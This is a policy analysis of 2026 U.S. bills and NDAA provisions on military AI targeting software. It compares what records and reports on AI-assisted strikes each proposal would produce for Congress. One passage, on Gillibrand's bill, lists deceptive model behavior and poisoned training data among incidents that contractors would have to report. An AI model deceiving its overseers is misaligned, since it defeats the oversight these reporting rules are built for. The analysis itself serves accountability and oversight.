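None of the three reporting laws tied to Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to keep records of AI's part in a joint strike. A Dutch minister who wanted to explain that part would probably need those records. In 2026 members of Congress introduced at least seven bills on military AI, and several would require such records or new reports to Congress. The provisions closest to becoming law are in the NDAA for fiscal 2027.

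### Where the defense policy bill stands

As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law. Rogers and Smith, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, released the first drafts together on May 26 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), but the Iran war soon divided the parties. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version on July 14, and the House passed its own on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Smith argued that supporting anything in defense now meant "de facto supporting this war" (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

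The House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, to the bill before sending it to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes for the act, and Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until it reached him. The rules on AI targeting could therefore depend on the outcome of the dispute over the act.

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House's drafts but no compromise with the Senate, and none appears to be public. The delay is not yet unusual, since Trump signed the previous year's law on December 18. But the bill will expire if it has not passed when this Congress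 ends on January 3, 2027.

The section numbers used here are those Just Security gave in July. Negotiators would probably renumber the sections in a compromise bill.

### The House provisions

Sara Jacobs, who had pressed Stanley about Maven in May, championed two provisions in the House bill. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. The committee's text lists systems for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to those targets and recommending attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Maven does nearly all of these things. Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, called the extension a "big change".

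The revised directive would have to address:

- human responsibility for decisions
- auditability and traceability
- measures to reduce risk
- testing and training
- people's ability to intervene
- categories of AI system, with the limits that apply to each

Congress would choose what the rules cover, but the Pentagon would write them. The Pentagon could meet the auditability requirement by saving every recommendation and the user's response, or by recording only which model was running that day. An investigator could answer three of the four questions from the first kind of record, but only the first question from the second.

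Section 1524 would also make the existing reporting duties more useful. The Pentagon must explain any change to the directive to the defense committees within 30 days, so the committees would see the directive's rules for checking targeting software. If the new directive required senior approval for such software, a decision to waive that approval should also trigger a notice. But the yearly list covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so it would still omit Maven unless Congress amended that law too.

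Trump had already ordered a new version of the directive by September 3. If the Pentagon has written one, section 1524 would set minimum requirements for it. A version that leaves out decision support would probably have to be revised again.

The other provision, section 1502, would create a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems. A third, section 1089, would direct the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to write doctrine for uncrewed autonomous systems, but would require only that their use comply with safety and legal requirements. The group has the largest AI-related budget request but would get the least specific instructions.

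### The Senate committee's provisions

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in the draft it finished on June 10. According to Liang, the committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed and takes substantial portions from another by Mark Kelly. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, which may help explain why Republicans accepted the language.

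Section 1647 would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Commanders and operators would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the circumstances in which they are using it. This standard is more precise than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it suits a weapon better than a program like Maven, which never uses force itself. An officer can always decline to act on Maven's suggestion, so having the power to intervene does not show that the officer considered the suggestion carefully.

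The section would also sort weapons and AI systems into two risk levels, put the directive's review process into law, and require tests in realistic conditions. Operators would train to question and override the software. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. This is the first such requirement in a defense policy bill with a real chance of passing.

A separate provision, section 1653, would require regulations that keep every use of force under a clear chain of command, so that nobody could treat the weapon as responsible. It would not give Congress any new information about a strike.

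The Senate draft prohibits three uses of AI:

1. Deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.
2. Certain kinds of surveillance inside the United States.
3. Lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment.

Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the same three prohibitions but would let the secretary of defense waive the third. The committee left out the waiver and a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

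Section 1647 would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Neither it nor the House's incident program would necessarily record the Minab school strike if officials there ignored the software's warnings, as CNN's sources said, because the software would not have failed. Strikes that result from misplaced trust in a correct-looking output could go unrecorded for the same reason. Just Security similarly finds the Senate bills in general better at detecting faulty systems than at showing how the faults affect civilians. To capture these cases, the repository would need to include any AI-assisted strike that harmed civilians, whether or not anyone thought the software was at fault.

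The Pentagon's independent testing office would test these systems, so the committee will have given the office more work and less money unless Congress reverses the proposed budget cut.

### What the separate Senate bills would require

Six Senate bills from 2026 deal with military AI. Tom Cotton is the only Republican among the sponsors.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Reviews and tests before systems enter service |
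| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | A named commander responsible for each use of AI weapons, with records and reports |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Approval of high-risk AI and notice to Congress |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Three prohibitions |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | System design that keeps people in control |
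| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | Study of how AI affects the people who use it |

The bills differ most on whether they cover decision support. Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the clearest, counting "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations" as high-consequence AI, so Maven would plainly fall under it. An official at least as senior as an under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to approve such a use in writing. The official would first have to make sure that testers had assessed the system, lawyers had reviewed it, and it kept logs good enough for investigations.

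Coons and Reed's bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, also applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" but exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's lawyers could argue that this exempts Maven, because the directive excludes it in almost the same words. Coons and Reed probably did not intend that, since the bill's title and most of its requirements mention AI capabilities separately from weapons. If the exception survives in the NDAA, Congress should add that it does not cover software that proposes targets.

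The bill's two risk levels also fit targeting software badly. The higher level covers weapons whose failure would endanger people, but it covers AI capabilities only if they use protected personal data or if their failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out the mission. The test for AI capabilities does not include danger to civilians. Maven would probably be in the higher level anyway, because headquarters depend on it, but the only extra duty the bill imposes at that level is a privacy assessment.

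Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, has the most detailed record-keeping requirements. AI-enabled weapons would have to save target selection data, "decision logic" and the operator's actions in enough detail for a later review of whether an attack followed the rules. The requirements exclude systems that are not weapons and those that only identify potential targets. They would cover a drone that picks out a truck and waits for approval, but probably not the headquarters software that put the truck on a list.

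The bill's reporting section is broader. It applies to any AI the department uses, and the exemptions for non-weapons do not extend to it. Every six months the secretary would have to send Congress after-action reports on "significant operational use" of AI, which would have to cover:

- how well the system performed and how effective human oversight was
- the risks and kinds of failure that officials had found
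- a detailed account of critical incidents, including any that killed or injured civilians
- recommendations for reducing harm

This bill would give Congress more information about a campaign like the one in Iran than any other Senate bill. It would answer the first question, partly answer the third and come closest to answering the fourth. The secretary would still decide which uses were significant and which deaths resulted from an incident involving AI. The Pentagon could also argue that the passage on casualties covers only outcomes inconsistent with the law of war, since that phrase comes at the end of the list. Congress could prevent this by requiring an entry for every AI-assisted strike that Pentagon assessors had linked to civilian harm.

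The reports would go to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers, but not to the appropriations committees, which fund Maven. They would probably not cover the start of the Iran war. If Congress passed the bill this December, the first report would arrive by June 2027. If "the preceding year" in the bill means the previous 12 months, that report would leave out the campaign's first 38 days.

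Schiff would also require the Pentagon to identify an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. He defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command over the weapon. For much of the Iran campaign, that could be Admiral Cooper. Naming him would show who answers to Congress, but investigators would also need the name of the officer who looked at the target.

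Gillibrand's bill would give Congress less detail but earlier notice. The secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first operational use of a category of high-consequence AI. The notice would describe the mission and the intended types of targets, summarize the tests and identify the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could give notice up to 48 hours after the first use.

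But the duty covers only the first use of a category, not each new system or war. The Pentagon has used Maven in targeting since at least 2019, so it could argue that the first use of target recommendation software happened years ago. Replacing Claude with Grok inside Maven might not count as a new category either. Requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress when it first uses a targeting system in a new conflict, or when the system's underlying model changes, would close most of this gap.

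Gillibrand would also make AI contractors report security breaches, tampering and worrying model behavior, some within 72 hours and others within seven days. The armed services committees would learn of them within another seven days. Reportable incidents include stolen models, poisoned data and deceptive behavior, but a mistaken target recommendation would not clearly qualify.

Coons and Reed's bill would require a yearly report to the defense committees until 2037 on "the administration of this section", without specifying what the report must contain. A few pages on how many reviews the Pentagon had completed would probably meet the requirement. The bill would also let an under secretary waive an updated legal review for a system used in a real conflict, and the waiver provision does not require notice to Congress.

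According to Just Security's account, the other three bills are useful mainly for the evidence they would create. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver for an autonomous weapon only if it made errors no more often than trained people doing similar work. A committee would find the same comparison just as useful for Maven, which the waiver rule does not cover.

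The bill by Kelly and Cotton would have the Pentagon find out where AI improves people's performance and where it makes their performance worse. The results would help investigators interpret logs, but the findings would describe staff in general, not any particular strike.

### A rule for checking targets

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced a different kind of reform in the House on July 17. Their proposal would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon would need human oversight or approval, except for missile defense. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), Sofia Guerra of the advocacy group Win Without War warned of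 failures from "bad data or rubber-stamp approvals".

The verification rule would do more to stop officers from approving targets without checking them than to catch bad data. An officer would have to consult a second source, and software that flagged people by their habits would no longer be enough without other evidence. But if software had proposed the Minab school as a target and an officer had checked it against the database that reportedly mislabeled it, the check would have confirmed the mistake. The rule would work better if the second source had to be recent and independent, such as new imagery that an analyst had examined.

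Congress would learn about these checks only if commanders wrote them down and someone asked for the files. Requiring a record of the source and its date would make the rule enforceable and give investigators much of what they need.

### Questions and existing reports

Members can also ask for information without passing a law. Hathaway and colleagues published their questions the day before the midterm elections, and a new committee chair could use them in January. But Jacobs asked a precise question in May and received an answer about policies that predate AI. To get further, a committee would need to ask for documents, set a deadline and be willing to issue a subpoena.

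Just Security proposes judging targeting software partly by how well it recognizes civilians and protected buildings and helps people see the risks to them. It also wants assessments of the likely effect on civilians before a system enters service, and reviews when AI may have contributed to harm. None of the six Senate bills systematically requires these assessments. The bills also don't address the speed of AI-assisted campaigns or transfers of the technology to other countries. Transfers matter because the yearly casualty report leaves out deaths caused by allies, even if they used American software.

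The bills from Coons and Reed, Schiff and Gillibrand would all create new reports without changing the ones Congress already receives about strikes. Amending the existing reports would be simpler. A new column in the casualty report's table of incidents could show whether software had proposed the target, ranked it, only displayed it or played no part. The Pentagon should also have to enter "unknown" where it cannot tell, as it apparently could not after the Al Qaim strike. A committee that saw many such entries would know that the records were inadequate.

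Congress could add the same item to the 48-hour incident report. The War Powers Resolution is harder to change, because a president would likely veto amendments to it. Congress could instead get the information through the incident report if it removed the exception for incidents that a president has already reported under the Resolution.

### What each proposal would reveal

The table shows what information would exist or reach Congress if each proposal became law as its sponsors wrote it.

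| Proposal | Was AI used? | At which step? | What did people do with its output? | Did it change what was struck or who was harmed? | Who would know, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House section 1524 | Depends on the Pentagon's rules | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | No | Pentagon keeps any records; defense committees see the rules within 30 days |
| House section 1502 | Only in reported incidents | Only in reported incidents | Unlikely | Unlikely | Pentagon, as reports arrive |
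| Senate section 1647 | Yes, for covered systems | Yes, for covered systems | Partly | Only if the system failed or nearly did | Pentagon, through records and a repository |
| Coons and Reed | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No | No | Defense committees, by January 31 each year |
| Schiff | Yes, for significant uses | Probably | A general assessment of oversight | Incidents that harmed civilians | Six committees, every six months |
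| Gillibrand | Yes, for new categories | In general terms | In logs, which the Pentagon keeps | No | Armed services committees, 15 days before first use or within 48 hours after it |
| Slotkin | No | No | No | No, though waivers need an error rate | Pentagon, when considering a waiver |
| Kelly | Probably, in records | Probably, in records | Partly | No | Pentagon |
| Kelly and Cotton | No | No | General findings about users | No | Pentagon, after a study |
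| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Only if commanders record the check | Only if recorded | Only if recorded | No | Commanders, before an attack |
| AI column in casualty and incident reports | Yes | Yes, in broad terms | No, unless Congress adds it | Partly, by comparing deaths with and without AI | Committees within 48 hours of an incident and by May 1 each year |

Most of the information in the table would stay inside the Pentagon. Inspectors general and investigators could still use those records later, but a committee that relied on section 1647 alone would have to know which strike to ask about before it could learn anything.

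### Would disclosure help adversaries?

Error rates by terrain, scoring thresholds and lists of data sources belong in a classified annex. An enemy who knew that a detector failed in snow, or what score a target needed before staff looked at it, could hide more effectively.

Other facts are much less sensitive. Once a bunker has been destroyed, its owners gain little from learning that software proposed it as a target. They gain even less from knowing what share of recommendations American officers rejected over a campaign. The administration disclosed similar facts when it suited it, in Stanley's declaration for the xAI case. Stanley chose what to disclose, so the declaration does not prove that every detail is safe to release, but it makes a blanket refusal hard to defend.

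Congress could require officials to give the committees the classified version promptly and publish an unclassified one later, for example a year after the strikes. The law should list the facts that the public version must contain, or officials could put nearly everything in the classified annex. Delay would make disclosure less useful, because the public might learn of a problem only after the war had ended. Totals that identify no system or place could come out sooner.

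### Would it slow operations?

Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily. He expects the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

His concern applies mainly to duties that come before an attack. If the software records each proposal and the user's response by default, the officer has nothing extra to do and Congress can read the records months later. Storing the data costs money, and engineers may need time to add the feature to older programs, but neither delays a strike.

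Checking each target against a second source takes time. If each check took ten minutes, the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran would require about 167 hours of work, or seven people on duty around the clock. A large headquarters could manage this. But if commanders wanted 1,000 decisions an hour, the pace that a former director of the geospatial agency thought possible with Maven, they would need about 167 people checking at once. Supporters of the rule should admit that it would limit a campaign at that pace, though that may be a reason to keep it, since an officer cannot verify a target in a few seconds.

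Expiry dates would partly address Bender's concern. Beyer's verification rule would lapse after five years, and Coons and Reed would limit each approval to three years. Congress would then have to review evidence of how the systems had performed before renewing or relaxing the rules.

### Would anyone read the reports?

The Pentagon already sends Congress many reports that make little difference. Another yearly document on "administration" would be easy to ignore, especially for a busy chairman. Even Schiff's much better reports might go unread if they ran to hundreds of pages of incidents every six months.

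An audit of 200 randomly chosen strikes would suit a small staff better. The auditors could count the targets that an officer had approved without opening any other evidence. If they found ten, or 5 percent, the true rate would probably lie between about 2 and 8 percent. If they found none, they could be about 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1.5 percent, which would still allow for nearly 200 such targets among the 13,000 in Iran.

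Members could understand that result from a single page, which would also point them to the cases worth reading in full. A random sample might miss rare disasters, so auditors should add every strike that assessors linked to civilian deaths and report the two groups separately. Keeping the logs is the more urgent reform because the method depends on them.

### Would it intrude on the president's powers?

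The proposals differ widely in how much they would limit a president. Requiring reports after the fact would not direct a military campaign. A general rule about checking targets would not either, though that is more open to dispute.

Two bills would give Congress a direct say over particular weapons. Under Coons and Reed's bill, a weapon that nobody continuously monitors could be exempt from most of the rules if the secretary judged it safer than supervised alternatives, notified the defense committees and received no objection from any of them within 30 days. The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply. But letting a single committee block the exemption has the same defect as the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *INS v. Chadha*. An administration could ignore the objection, and a court might then strike down the whole exemption or keep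 it without the committees' power to block it.

Gillibrand's bill avoids that problem. For autonomous weapons outside its exceptions, the Pentagon would need a joint resolution, passed by both chambers and signed by the president, that names the system and its mission. The permission would last three years. This is constitutionally sounder but much stricter, since a weapon could not enter service if Congress failed to act. The bill limits Senate debate to ten hours and bars amendments, so opponents could still defeat the resolution but could not delay a vote indefinitely.
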